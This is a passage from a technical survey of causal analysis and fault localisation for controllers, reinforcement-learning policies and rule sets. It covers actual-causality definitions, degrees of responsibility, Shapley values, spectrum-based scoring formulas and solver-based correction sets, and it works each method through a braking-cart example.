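To test whether the first network's vote is a cause, we put the second network's vote in W and change it to "brake". If the first vote is then "brake", the cart brakes and stops in time, which satisfies AC2(a). If it is "hold", the first and third networks form a majority and the cart crashes, which satisfies AC2(b). The first vote is therefore a cause, and by symmetry so are the other two. AC3 excludes irrelevant additions to a cause, such as the log entry in "the network voted to hold and wrote a line to the log".

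AC2(b) matters when one potential cause preempts another. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test because Billy's rock would otherwise have shattered the bottle, but it passes under the contingency that Billy does not throw. Billy's throw would likewise pass under the contingency that Suzy does not throw. AC2(b) prevents it from counting as a cause, provided that the model has a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle. That variable is on the path from Billy's throw to the shattering, and its actual value is "no". If Suzy does not throw and this variable is reset to "no", the bottle survives, so Billy's throw fails AC2(b).

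### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern turn this definition into a measure. If k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on X = x, the *degree of responsibility* of X = x is 1/(k + 1), or 0 if X = x is not a cause. Each network in the vote of three has a responsibility of 1/2, because one other vote must change first. In an 11–0 vote, five others must change before one vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each member of the majority has a responsibility of 1. A low score therefore means that other components would have produced the same result, so changing the component alone would not have helped. The same redundancy can occur between neurons in a single network.

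The degree of responsibility assumes that everyone knows the facts and the equations. For an agent that is uncertain about them, Chockler and Halpern define a *degree of blame*, the expected degree of responsibility over the situations that the agent considered possible before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

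Finding causes is hard in the worst case. Eiter and Lukasiewicz showed that deciding whether X = x is an actual cause under the 2001 definition is NP-complete if every variable has two possible values. In general it is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder. This class covers questions of whether some choice works against every reply. The choice is the contingency in AC2(a), and the replies are the ways of resetting variables in AC2(b). An algorithm can compute a degree of responsibility by using binary search to find the smallest k, and the number of questions of this kind it must answer grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

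### Causes in counterexamples and logs

A model checker's counterexample records which basic conditions are true in each state. One way to explain it is to find the smallest sets of these truth values that, if reversed, would remove the violation. Beer and colleagues (2009) use a similar idea to mark causes on a counterexample. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) describes the general approach, in which an item's responsibility is 1/n if the smallest cause containing it has n items.

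Suppose a warning lamp comes on at (7, 2) and the specification requires the cart to brake one step later, but the cart holds speed at (4, 3). Reversing either "the lamp is on" at (7, 2) or "the cart is not braking" at (4, 3) removes the violation, so each is a cause, and a reader can see how the trace breaks the specification. For "always d ≥ 0", however, the only cause is the negative distance at the end, because reversing a truth value in a recorded trace does not recompute the states that follow. This kind of explanation is therefore useful for understanding a complicated specification, but it does not identify the decision that led to the violation.

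Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, search for decisions, using a large log of failed and successful runs. They translate the definition into three requirements:

1. In some run, the candidate cause occurs and the failure follows.
2. In some other run, neither occurs.
3. In every run that resembles the first in the variables on the causal path, the candidate cause leads to the failure.

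Two examples are enough for the first two requirements, so the algorithm looks for them in a small sample of the log and enlarges the sample if it finds none. The third requirement concerns every run, and the algorithm checks it using abstraction refinement, which merges nearby states and, whenever the check fails, removes merged states that match no real state. The search may never finish, but Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour prove that any cause it returns also holds in the full log. They leave out AC3, so a cause may include irrelevant parts. They also give the problem's complexity as DP-complete, a lower class than Σ₂ᴾ, although their written definition is essentially the 2001 one.

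The merging saves considerable time. For Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must touch down on a pad, the method processed up to 80,000 runs in under 250 seconds. Without merging, the constraint solver Z3 reached the 1,200-second limit at 20,000 runs, and a direct search of the data reached it at 55,000. With 1,000 runs of another task, increasing the starting sample from 1% to 10% of the log cut the number of refinement steps from 28 to 2 and the time from about a second to a tenth of a second.

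In one Lunar Lander example, two runs reach the same position, 0.32 units left of the pad's centre. One controller fires the left engine and lands within 0.02 units of the centre. The other fires the main engine and ends up 0.36 units to the left, so Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour identify that firing as the actual cause of the failure. But the successful controller also made all the later decisions in its run, so the failing controller might still have failed if it had fired the left engine once. The comparison does show that a good enough controller could have landed from that state, which makes the state a bug in the sense of the previous section. The two situations may also have been less alike than they seem, because the analysis compares the landers' positions and velocities but not their tilt.

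### Causes in a controller's behaviour

Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, do test changes to the failing controller itself. They treat it as a black box, look only at which output it gives for each input, and assume an exact simulator without chance outcomes. Their method has three stages:

1. Divide the inputs and outputs into cells, and keep making the cells smaller until a table that assigns one output cell to each input cell reproduces the violation.
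2. Fill in such tables at random until one of them satisfies the specification.
3. Move the entries of the successful table back towards the original ones, a small step at a time, and keep each step only if the run still succeeds.

The entries that still differ at the end form the cause, and the final table is a repair. If no random table succeeds, the method reports that the controller's behaviour is probably not the cause. For example, 3,838 failures in a row give 95% confidence that at most one table in a thousand would succeed. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that many successful tables may still exist, because even a millionth of 10²⁰ tables is 10¹⁴ tables.

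They tested the method on Mountain Car, in which a weak car must back up one slope to gain enough momentum to climb the other. The controller, a small neural network, did not reach the goal within the limit of 110 steps. The table had 252 input cells and 20 output cells, and the method attributed the failure to the controller's output in 153 of the input cells. Replacing the controller with the final table brought the car to its goal. Stage 3 took 9,149 seconds, almost all of it in the simulator, and using binary search instead of single steps reduced this to 4,965 seconds.

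This works as a repair but localises the fault poorly, since it identifies 61% of the table as the cause. The set cannot be minimal, although Lu and colleagues present a proof that it is. A run of 110 steps can enter at most 110 cells, so at least 43 of the 153 changed entries have no effect on the repaired run and could be restored without harm. This is probably because the algorithm considers each possible step back only once. A later change may reroute the car around a cell that mattered earlier, and the algorithm does not return to that cell. The search also starts from a random table, far from the original controller, so it may stop at a large cause when a much smaller one exists elsewhere.

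The repair also covers only one initial state and may cause failures from others. *Repairing Neural Network-based Control Policies with Safety Preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an algorithm that protects the initial states from which the controller already succeeds. The algorithm repaired 81.4% of the failing region of initial states in Mountain Car and 23.5% in an underwater vehicle task.

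### Sharing responsibility with the Shapley value

The measure 1/(k + 1) depends only on the easiest way to make a component decisive. As Baier and colleagues point out, a state that is decisive in a single combination with three others therefore scores higher than one that is decisive in hundreds of combinations with four others. They instead use the Shapley value, which takes every combination into account. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), economists originally designed the Shapley value to divide a surplus fairly among the producers who jointly created it.

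The players in this case are the states of the system. Baier and colleagues take a counterexample and a set C of states. States in C may choose any of their transitions, while every other state on the counterexample must repeat the choice it made there. Let v(C) be 1 if the states in C can then ensure that the specification holds, and 0 if not. If S is the set of all states, the responsibility of a state s is

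The responsibility of s, written Resp(s), is its Shapley value, which is the average change in v when s is added to the elements that precede it, taken over all orderings of S: Resp(s) = Σ over C ⊆ S∖{s} of [ |C|! (|S| − |C| − 1)! / |S|! ] · [ v(C ∪ {s}) − v(C) ].

Equivalently, if the states join C one at a time in a random order, the responsibility of s is the probability that the violation becomes avoidable when s joins.

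The result depends on how states outside both C and the counterexample behave. The *optimistic* version assumes they act to satisfy the specification, and the *pessimistic* version assumes they act to violate it. For the cart, the optimistic version assumes that an ideal driver takes over after any departure from the recorded run. Freeing any one of the first four states is then enough to avoid the crash, but freeing (1, 3) never helps.

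| State | Fault? | But-for cause? | Optimistic responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | no | no | 1/4 |
| (9, 1) | no | no | 1/4 |
| (7, 2) | no | yes | 1/4 |
| (4, 3) | yes | yes | 1/4 |
| (1, 3) | no | no | 0 |

The four states that share the responsibility are the four bugs of the previous section. This is expected because both notions depend on whether a better policy could still have avoided the violation. In *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024), the safe region is the "winning region" of a game between a player who tries to stay safe and one who tries to reach a bad state. For a "never" specification, the optimistic version always gives equal shares to the states that have any responsibility, so it can narrow down the states in a run but cannot rank those that remain.

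The pessimistic version assumes the worst driver after any departure. Only state (10, 0) can then prevent the crash alone, by having the cart stand still forever, and it receives the largest share. The cart's actual rules are better than the worst driver and worse than the ideal one, so neither version describes them. The but-for test is more informative for someone who wants to repair this particular policy.

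The optimistic values for "never" specifications take polynomial time to compute. In the pessimistic version, deciding whether a state has any responsibility is NP-complete, and computing its value is as hard as counting the combinations in which it is decisive. Baier and colleagues therefore developed a refinement algorithm that identifies the responsible states without computing their values. On large models with few such states, it can be several orders of magnitude faster. In a case study, they combined it with a method of grouping states to locate an error in a model of a medical laboratory.

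### Dependence on the model

These results depend on which variables the analyst chooses. In the replays at the start of this section, the cart departed from its rules once. If the variable is instead the policy's permanent entry for the state (10, 0), as in the tables of Lu and colleagues, changing that entry to "hold" keeps the cart at (10, 0) for ever, so the first acceleration becomes a but-for cause. Shapley values also depend on how the variables are grouped. R1 fired in three of the four responsible states and R2 in one, so adding up the states' shares gives R1 three quarters of the responsibility. If the players are the rules themselves, each can avert the crash alone, so each receives half.

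Degrees of responsibility also depend on which alternatives the analyst permits. In the model that records whose rock hits the bottle, Chockler and Halpern give Suzy's throw a responsibility of 1, because it is decisive if Billy throws and misses. If the analyst rules out that case because Billy never misses, its responsibility drops to 1/2. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) therefore warns against comparing responsibility values between runs or models. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* claims only that the values can rank events by causal relevance, even if their exact size means nothing.

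Halpern replies that the choice of variables reflects what the analyst cares about. Suppose lightning and an arsonist's match would each be enough to start a forest fire. An analyst who also wants to know how the fire started can add variables for the mechanism. The verdict on the lightning may then change, which Halpern considers desirable. This defence is reasonable when engineers agree on what they could change in a policy. But two engineers who model the same log differently may blame different decisions without either making a mistake, so a causal diagnosis is hard to interpret without its list of variables and permitted changes.

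Another objection is that the definition keeps changing. In one counterexample to the 2001 version, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots a prisoner with another gun. That version counts A's loading as a cause of the death. Halpern and Pearl tightened AC2(b) in 2005 to exclude this, but other problems remained. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned. Both versions count the antidote as a cause of the drinker's survival, because it would have saved the drinker if there had been poison. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern added a theory of what is normal, which can exclude far-fetched contingencies. He also showed that a property used in the early complexity results does not hold for the 2005 version.

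The 2015 version is simpler because contingencies can only hold other variables at their actual values, not change them. This makes AC2(b) unnecessary and excludes both A's loading and the antidote as causes in their own right. In the example of the three networks, no single vote is a cause any more, but any two votes together are, and each vote is "part of a cause". If an item's responsibility is defined as 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest cause that contains it, the degrees of responsibility remain 1/2 for each of the three votes and 1/6 for each vote in the 11–0 election.

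Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. He proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions, so the revisions do not affect the verdicts on (7, 2) and (4, 3). They matter mainly for policies with redundant parts, such as the voting networks.

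## Ranking suspects by comparing failing and passing runs

Most of the methods described so far need a model or a simulator. An engineer without either may still have logs of many runs, some of which failed. *Spectrum-based fault localisation* looks for the parts of a system that were active more often in failing runs than in passing ones. Software engineers developed it for ordinary programs, where a part is active if a test executes it. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (de Souza, Chaim and Kon, 2016) describes Tarantula, a method from the early 2000s that coloured a program's statements according to how suspicious they were.

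In a policy, the component can be a rule, which is active when it fires, or a state, which is active when the agent visits it. DeepFault scores neurons in the same way, and *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) scores the actions of language-model agents over repeated runs. The method works less well for written instructions because, as *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out, an agent loads a whole document at once and no log shows which instructions it followed.

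The method needs four counts for each component:

| | Failing runs | Passing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Component active | ef | ep |
| Component not active | nf | np |

Let F = ef + nf be the number of failing runs and P = ep + np the number of passing runs. A formula then turns the counts into a *suspiciousness score*. Two of the best-known formulas are:

Tarantula = (ef/F) / (ef/F + ep/P)

Ochiai = ef / √(F · (ef + ep))

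Tarantula compares how often a component is active in failing runs with how often it is active in passing runs. Ochiai is the geometric mean of the share of failing runs in which the component is active and the share of its active runs that fail. Tarantula gives the top score of 1 to any component active in at least one failing run and no passing runs. Ochiai gives 1 only if the component is also active in every failing run.

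### The cart's scores

Suppose the log has seven runs of the cart, all starting from rest. The table lists the speeds at which each rule fires.

| Starting distance | Result | R1 (accelerate) | R2 (hold) | R3 (brake) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | crash | 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | crash | 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | stops at 0 | 0, 1 | 2 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 7 | stops at 1 | 0, 1 | 2 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 6 | stops at 2 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
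| 5 | never moves | – | 0 | – |
| 2 | never moves | – | – | 0 |

All three rules fire in both crashes, so only the passing runs can separate them. R1 fires in three passing runs, and R2 and R3 fire in four each. Ochiai scores R1 at 2/√(2 · 5) = 0.63 and the other two at 2/√(2 · 6) = 0.58. Tarantula scores them at 0.63 and 0.56. Both formulas rank R1 first, although the fault in both crashes was R2's decision to hold speed.

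Without the two runs in which the cart never moves, all three rules would tie under either formula. More runs from rest would not move R2 above R1, because every such run that uses R1 later uses R2 as well, so R2 would be used in at least as many passing runs as R1.

The rules are too coarse as components, since R2 is harmless at speeds 0 to 2. Splitting each rule by speed gives these scores:

| Component | ef | ep | Tarantula | Ochiai |
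|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 at speed 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| R1 at speed 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| R1 at speed 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| R2 at speed 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| R3 at speed 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| R2 or R3 at any lower speed | 0 | 1 to 4 | 0 | 0 |

The faulty component now ties with two others for the highest possible score. One of them, R1 at speed 2, contains a but-for cause of the crash. The other, R3 at speed 3, brakes when a crash is already unavoidable. Further runs from rest cannot break the tie, because a cart that accelerates at speed 2 always goes on to hold speed and then brake at speed 3.

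Crashes that start in motion do not break the tie under Tarantula either, which still gives all three components a score of 1 because none of them is active in a passing run. They do break it under Ochiai, but they can put the wrong component first. If we add a run from (4, 3), where R1 never fires, the Ochiai score of R1 at speed 2 falls to 0.82. If we also add a run from (1, 3), where only R3 fires before the crash, R3 at speed 3 stays at 1.0, while R2 at speed 3 falls to 0.87 and R1 at speed 2 falls to 0.71. R3 now ranks first, although it is not at fault. Leaving out runs that start outside the safe region would prevent this, but the analyst would have to know where that region is.

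The choice of component also matters in ordinary programs. *Extending Delta Debugging Minimization for Spectrum-Based Fault Localization* (Kapugama, 2026) tested 136 small faulty programs. When the components were single statements, a developer working down the ranking typically had to read about half the program to reach the fault, which is no better than chance. A score that combined statements with the conditions controlling them reduced this to 19% of the program for the best formulas.

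### Replacing decisions at random

Counting visits to states is not enough if nearly every run visits the same ones. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, therefore change the policy's decisions at random and count what happens. They first choose a *default action*, such as repeating the previous action. The method then works as follows:

1. When a run reaches a state for the first time, replace the policy's action there with the default action, with a fixed probability. Keep to this choice if the run returns to the state.
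2. At the end, mark the run as passing or failing, for example according to whether the reward exceeded a threshold.
3. For each state, take the runs that visited it and count how many passed and failed with the policy's action, and how many with the default action.
4. Compute the scores from these four counts and rank the states.

The aim is to find the decisions that matter most for success. No one knows the correct ranking, so Pouget and colleagues test a ranking indirectly with a *pruned policy*, which keeps the original action in the top-ranked states and takes the default action everywhere else. If the ranking is good, the pruned policy should perform well even if it keeps few of the original actions.

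The researchers tested this on MiniGrid, a grid world with a wall to get around, on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and on 23 Atari games. CartPole's states are continuous and the games' states are images, so they rounded the numbers and shrank the images to make states recur. They used four formulas, including Tarantula and Ochiai, and took the best result at each point, which somewhat overstates the method's performance. The table shows how much of the original policy was needed to recover 90% of its reward, using the method's ranking and using a random one.

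| Task | States kept | States kept, random ranking | Steps using original policy | Steps, random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Seaquest | 48% | 94% | 92% | 91% |

The ranking clearly beats a random one when measured by states, but the result is weaker when measured by steps. In the 17 games where the pruned policies recovered 90% of the reward, they followed the original policy in a median of 91% of steps. In Seaquest, BattleZone and Phoenix, the ranking needed at least as many steps as a random one. Pouget and colleagues write that pruned policies often take the default action in 90% of states, but at this level of reward they did so only in Breakout.

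In the other six games, the pruned policies never recovered 90% of the reward. The test runs had visited too few states, so even keeping the original decision in every visited state was not enough. More runs would help, but Pouget and colleagues do not consider this scalable and recommend better state abstractions instead. For Breakout, they described each state by the positions of the ball and paddle. The pruned policy then needed 40% of states instead of 10%, but followed the original policy in only 41% of steps instead of 54%.

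McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, replaced the suspiciousness formulas with a direct estimate of each decision's effect:

C(s, a) = V(a) − average of V(a′) over random alternatives a′

Here V(a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a at that step and follows its policy at all other steps. On 20 MiniGrid tasks with lava to avoid, pruned policies based on this ranking performed about as well as those based on the suspiciousness scores. McNamee and Chockler report no overall improvement but argue that the causal measure is more direct and easier to interpret.

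The similarity is to be expected because the earlier method replaces actions at random, which makes it a kind of randomised experiment. Its counts therefore reflect the effect of each decision and not just a correlation in the logs. Randomly changing several decisions in one run could also show that they matter together. For example, when a cart always accelerates, no single decision is a but-for cause of its crash, so an estimate that changes one decision at a time finds almost no effect anywhere.

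### Important decisions and harmful ones

A decision can matter for success without being a fault. When the cart starts from rest at distance 8, R3 brakes at (1, 2) and the cart stops just in time. If R3 repeated its previous action there, the cart would hold its speed and crash, so braking at (1, 2) is both important and correct.

A faulty decision can also appear to make no difference. In the run from distance 10, the cart accelerates at (7, 2) and then wrongly holds speed at (4, 3). If the default is to repeat the previous action, the cart accelerates at (4, 3) instead, but it is already at top speed, so it crashes exactly as before. If the default is to brake, the same decision makes a large difference.

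Pouget and colleagues also compared a good CartPole policy with a poor one. In the 10% of states ranked most important for the good policy, the two policies chose the same action 80% of the time. They differed mostly in lower-ranked states, so someone looking for the poor policy's mistakes would find few at the top of the list. This was preliminary work on a single task.

The same four counts can be used to find harmful decisions or to rank decisions by importance. A decision is likely to be harmful if runs fail more often with the policy's action than with the default, and the formulas printed in *Ranking Policy Decisions* would put the states with such decisions first. A ranking by importance should start with states where runs fail more often with the default, so the experiments presumably used the formulas with passing and failing runs swapped. The experiments with pruned policies tested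 only the ranking by importance, so they do not show how well the method would find faults.

### Tests with injected faults

*Fault Localization for Reinforcement Learning* (Morán, Bertolino and colleagues, 2023) looks for faults with a method called SBFL4RL, which divides the states into groups and treats each group as a component. The method runs the agent for 100 episodes, labels the half with the lowest total reward as failing, and ranks the groups with Ochiai2, a variant of Ochiai that also uses the count np. The groups were 20 ranges of the pole's angle in CartPole and 20 ranges of the craft's horizontal position in Lunar Lander.

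To create a known fault, the researchers changed the reward in one group to −25 and trained 30 agents on each task. The faulty group usually ranked at or near the top. Its fault-free neighbours also scored highly because agents tend to pass through them just before or after the faulty group. Rule R3 at speed 3 ties with the cart's fault for the same reason.

This test is easier than it looks. CartPole normally gives a reward of +1 per step, but the total rewards in the researchers' worked example go as low as −68, so the penalty must still have applied when they tested the trained agent. Any episode that entered the faulty group therefore lost reward, whatever the agent decided there. The method found where the penalty was, which is useful for debugging a reward function, but the result is weak evidence that it can find a bad decision.

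Injected faults are also common in research on ordinary programs. De Souza and colleagues note that most evaluations used small programs with a single fault each, whereas real programs may contain several faults that interact. They give this as one reason software companies rarely use the method.

### Suspicious regions in robot control

The largest recent study on learned policies, *VoxelSBFL* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026), examines four vision-language-action models, which move robot arms based on camera images and a written instruction. The components are small cubes of space called *voxels*, and a voxel is active if the tip of the arm passes through it. The method uses earlier attempts to score how suspicious each voxel is, then gives a new attempt the highest score among the voxels the arm visits.

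The researchers compared 34 formulas on 96,000 simulated attempts to pick up an object. For each formula, they measured the probability that a random failed attempt scores higher than a random successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best two formulas, Harmonic Mean and Rogot2, reached 0.704. Tarantula reached 0.655 and Ochiai only 0.471, slightly worse than guessing.

Ochiai's failure probably comes from combining its formula with the rule that a single voxel determines an attempt's score. Between 55% and 71% of attempts failed, depending on the model, so a voxel that every attempt visits, such as one near the arm's starting position, gets an Ochiai score between 0.74 and 0.84. A voxel visited by one in ten failed attempts and no successful ones gets only 0.32. If all attempts pass through the same few voxels near the start, they all receive much the same score.

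Tarantula has the opposite weakness, since it gives a voxel a score of 1 after just one failed attempt if no successful attempt goes there. Halving the voxel width makes such cases more common, and Tarantula's results fell to between 0.51 and 0.55. With voxels 2.5 times the standard width, they rose to between 0.69 and 0.76, and Tarantula ranked first or second for all four models. Harmonic Mean changed much less. The best formula therefore depends on how finely the analyst divides the space, so evidence that a formula works well on programs is not enough to choose one for a policy.

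Harmonic Mean also did better with more data. It scored about 0.55 after learning from 10 attempts, which covered 5% to 9% of the voxels that new attempts visited, and 0.65 after learning from 200, which covered 56% to 69%. Suspicious regions are also specific to a particular policy and task. Scores from the pick-up task were of limited use for the task of moving one object near another, where Harmonic Mean reached only 0.572.

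These figures measure only how well the scores predict failure. Kanwal and colleagues explain that they could not test fault localisation directly because nobody knows which voxel caused each failure. A high-scoring voxel may be where the grasp went wrong, where an earlier error became visible, or where the robot was trying to recover. Engineers can use the scores to decide which part of a recording to watch first, but they still have to work out what went wrong.

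### Correlation and its remedies

Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues (2026) object in *Causality-Based Fault Localization* that suspiciousness scores are "fundamentally associational". The scores rank components by how closely their activity correlates with failure, whereas a developer wants to know what caused the failure. They are least reliable when several faults could each cause the failure alone, when one fault takes effect before another can, or when later steps hide a fault's effect. The researchers make the same objection to methods that change the code and rerun the tests but only compute another statistic from the results.

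The tool SoftRex changes pieces of a program and estimates each piece's degree of responsibility from how many other changes it takes to alter the failure. It lowers the score of changes that are large or break previously passing tests. On Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, it ranked the faulty code first 16% more often than existing tools using the same set of changes.

A similar method could test the cart's three tied suspects. Like the but-for replays in the previous section, it would clear R3 and leave R1 at speed 2 and R2 at speed 3 as suspects, but it would do so for both crashes in the log. The tests would also have to require the cart to make progress. If they check only "always d ≥ 0", replacing R1 with "always brake" looks like a perfect repair, because a cart that starts at rest far from the wall then never moves.

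Interventions like these need a simulator or a robot that can safely repeat the run. If only logs are available, an analyst can still look for combinations of states instead of scoring each state separately. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes failing episodes with rules based on which abstract states are present and which are absent. These rules can capture a failure that needs two conditions together, but they can still pick out states that occur after the agent's mistake. In one of the paper's CartPole examples, the pole leans so far that the agent has to push the cart over the border. The rule correctly describes this failure but does not identify the earlier mistake that led to it.

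The lack of suitable runs is easier to deal with. A verifier may return only one counterexample, and the formulas also need passing runs. Kapugama's method starts from a single failing input and repeatedly shortens it, keeping both the versions that still fail and those that pass. For example, a program that miscounts letters fails on "accurate", "rate" and "e" but passes on "accu" and "ra". For the cart, we could shorten the starting distance from 10 until the crash disappears. The cart still crashes from 9 but not from 8, and comparing those two runs leaves the same three suspects as before: R1 at speed 2, R2 at speed 3 and R3 at speed 3.

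## Which rule is to blame in a discrete rule set

Comparing failing runs with passing ones left three possible causes of the cart's failure, one in each rule. When the rules are readable and the environment model is exact, a solver can narrow these down by computing what would have happened if a rule had been different. Identifying the faulty rule still doesn't complete the diagnosis, because a rule can be wrong in several ways that need different repairs.

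### Four kinds of defect

| Defect | Example for the cart | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | R3 accelerates when d is below 3 | Make R3 brake |
| Condition too broad or too narrow | R1 applies from distance 4 instead of 6 | Move the threshold back |
| Missing rule or distinction | No rule takes the speed into account | Add a condition on speed |
| Bad interaction or priority | A fourth rule, "brake at speed 3 if d is below 6", comes last in a list where the first matching rule acts | Move the rule to the top |

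In the last example, the new rule never fires because R2 or R3 always matches first. Each rule would be acceptable in some other list, so the fault is in their order.

The first two kinds of defect are often easy to repair once someone has found the faulty rule. A missing distinction is harder to recognise, because changing a threshold or action in the existing rules cannot make up for it.

### Correction sets

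*Cause Clue Clauses* (Jose and Majumdar, 2010) presents BugAssist, a tool that finds faulty statements in C programs. It builds a formula asserting that the program ran as written, on the input that failed, and still met its specification. These claims contradict one another, so the tool looks for the fewest program statements it can drop from the formula to remove the contradiction.

The same method works for the cart. The formula has variables for the distance, speed and action at each step, and it consists of these parts:

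- The cart starts at (10, 0).
- Each action changes the speed and distance as the environment model prescribes.
- The distance is never negative during the first ten steps.
- At every step, if λ₁ is true and d is at least 6, the cart accelerates. R2 and R3 have similar constraints with λ₂ and λ₃.
- λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are true.

The variables λ₁ to λ₃ are *selectors*. If a selector is false, its rule no longer applies, and the solver may choose any action wherever the rule would have fired. A MaxSAT solver must satisfy every hard constraint and as many soft constraints as possible. Only the constraints that each selector be true are soft. If the starting state or the specification were soft too, the solver could remove the contradiction by violating one of those instead of disabling a rule.

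The selectors that the solver sets to false form a *correction set*, a smallest set of components that can be changed to make the specification hold. For the cart, giving up R1 is enough, because the cart can then hold its speed at (7, 2) and the other rules bring it to rest. BugAssist then adds a hard constraint that rules out this set and looks for another. With R1 back in force, the solver finds that giving up R2 is also enough, because the cart can then brake at (4, 3). With R1 and R2 both in force, giving up R3 does not help, because every action at (1, 3) ends in a crash, so the solver does not report R3 as a suspect.

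Other failing runs can help distinguish R1 from R2. Jose and Majumdar rank suspects by how often the tool reports them over several runs. In a crash that starts at (4, 3), R1 never fires, so the tool reports only R2. In a crash that starts at (1, 3), the formula is contradictory even without the rules, so the tool reports none of them. Suspiciousness scores had ranked R3 first when the log included such a run.

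The analyst can also give each step its own selector. The correction sets for the cart are then the acceleration at (7, 2) and the decision to hold speed at (4, 3), which are the run's two but-for causes. Jose and Majumdar similarly give each repetition of a program's loop its own selectors.

BugAssist was tested on TCAS, a 173-line program for avoiding aircraft collisions, in versions with one to three injected faults. In 1,367 of 1,440 runs, the reported lines included the faulty one. On average, a programmer would still have had to check about 8% of the code, or roughly 14 lines. At some of these lines, a change would only hide the fault. In one version, they include the final return statement, which a programmer could change to return the right answer whatever the program had computed before. The method also became slow on larger programs, taking almost 11 hours on one of them.

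Jose and Majumdar acknowledge that BugAssist cannot detect missing code, because the formula contains no constraint for that code that could be dropped. The tool looks for a change to the existing code instead. For the cart, its output lists R1 and R2 but does not indicate that the rules ignore speed.

### Choosing a repair

A correction set shows that some other behaviour of a rule would have prevented the crash. It does not supply a new rule, because the solver may choose a different action each time the old rule would have fired. BugAssist can test simple repairs, such as raising or lowering a constant by one. For the cart, no such change to the thresholds 3 and 6 prevents the crash from distance 10.

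The next simplest repair is to change a rule's action. The table shows where the cart stops under each of three repairs when it starts at speed 0.

| Starting distance | Original rules | R1 always holds | R2 always brakes | R2 brakes at speed 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | crash | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | crash | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

All three repairs satisfy "always d ≥ 0". But if R1 always holds, the cart never moves, and if R2 always brakes, the cart stops well short of the wall in the three cases that used to work. If the cart must also come within 2 of the wall, only the last repair passes from all five distances. It changes the policy's action in three states, (3, 3), (4, 3) and (5, 3), which are the policy's only faults.

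Splitting R1 by speed, so that it accelerates only below speed 2, would also work from these five starting distances. But it would change decisions that are not faults, and it would leave the three faults in place for any cart that reaches them at speed 3. Splitting R2 is therefore the better repair.

Both repairs add a condition on speed, and some such condition is necessary. Suppose the cart must get within 2 of the wall when it starts from rest at any distance from 3 to 6. If its rules depend on distance alone, the cart must accelerate at all four distances, or it would never move when started at one of them. But then a cart that starts at (6, 0) would pass through (5, 1) and (3, 2) to (0, 3) and crash. The defect is therefore that the rules don't distinguish between speeds. Even the split R2 needs a further case for speed 0, because under it a cart at rest at distance 5 never moves.

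### Commands that break a probability bound

When the specification bounds a probability, preventing one failing run may not be enough to satisfy it. *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* looks for the smallest set of rules that can break the bound. Its models are written as *guarded commands*, each with a condition and a list of possible updates with their probabilities. For the cart with the weak motor, R1 becomes "if d is at least 6, the speed rises by 1 with probability 0.1 and stays the same with probability 0.9".

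If an analyst deletes some of the commands, the system stops in any state where no remaining command applies. A set of commands is *critical* if the probability of a violation still exceeds the bound when only those commands remain. The method searches for the smallest critical set by solving a mixed integer linear program, which minimises a sum under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. In its simplest form, the program minimises

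(sum of x_c over all commands c) − ½ · p_start

where x_c is 1 if the command c stays and 0 if not, and p_s is a lower bound on the probability of a violation from state s. The constraints are:

- p_start must exceed the permitted probability.
- p_s is 1 if s is a forbidden state.
- In any other state, p_s is at most the average of p over the next states, weighted by their probabilities. Outcomes whose commands are missing contribute 0.

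The term ½ · p_start breaks ties between sets of equal size in favour of the most probable violation, but it is too small to outweigh an extra command. If two states lead only to each other, any shared value satisfies the equations, even though neither state can reach a violation. The program therefore needs additional constraints that require a path out of such loops.

Deciding whether a critical set of a given size exists is NP-complete. In the experiments, the models had up to 96,420 states but no more than 78 commands. Many searches reached the ten-minute limit, but in almost all of them the solver had already found a critical set and only lacked a proof that it was the smallest. A counterexample can be much shorter when described by its commands instead of its states. For one model of the FireWire protocol, the smallest part of the state space that breaks the bound has 412 states, while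 the whole model has only 68 commands.

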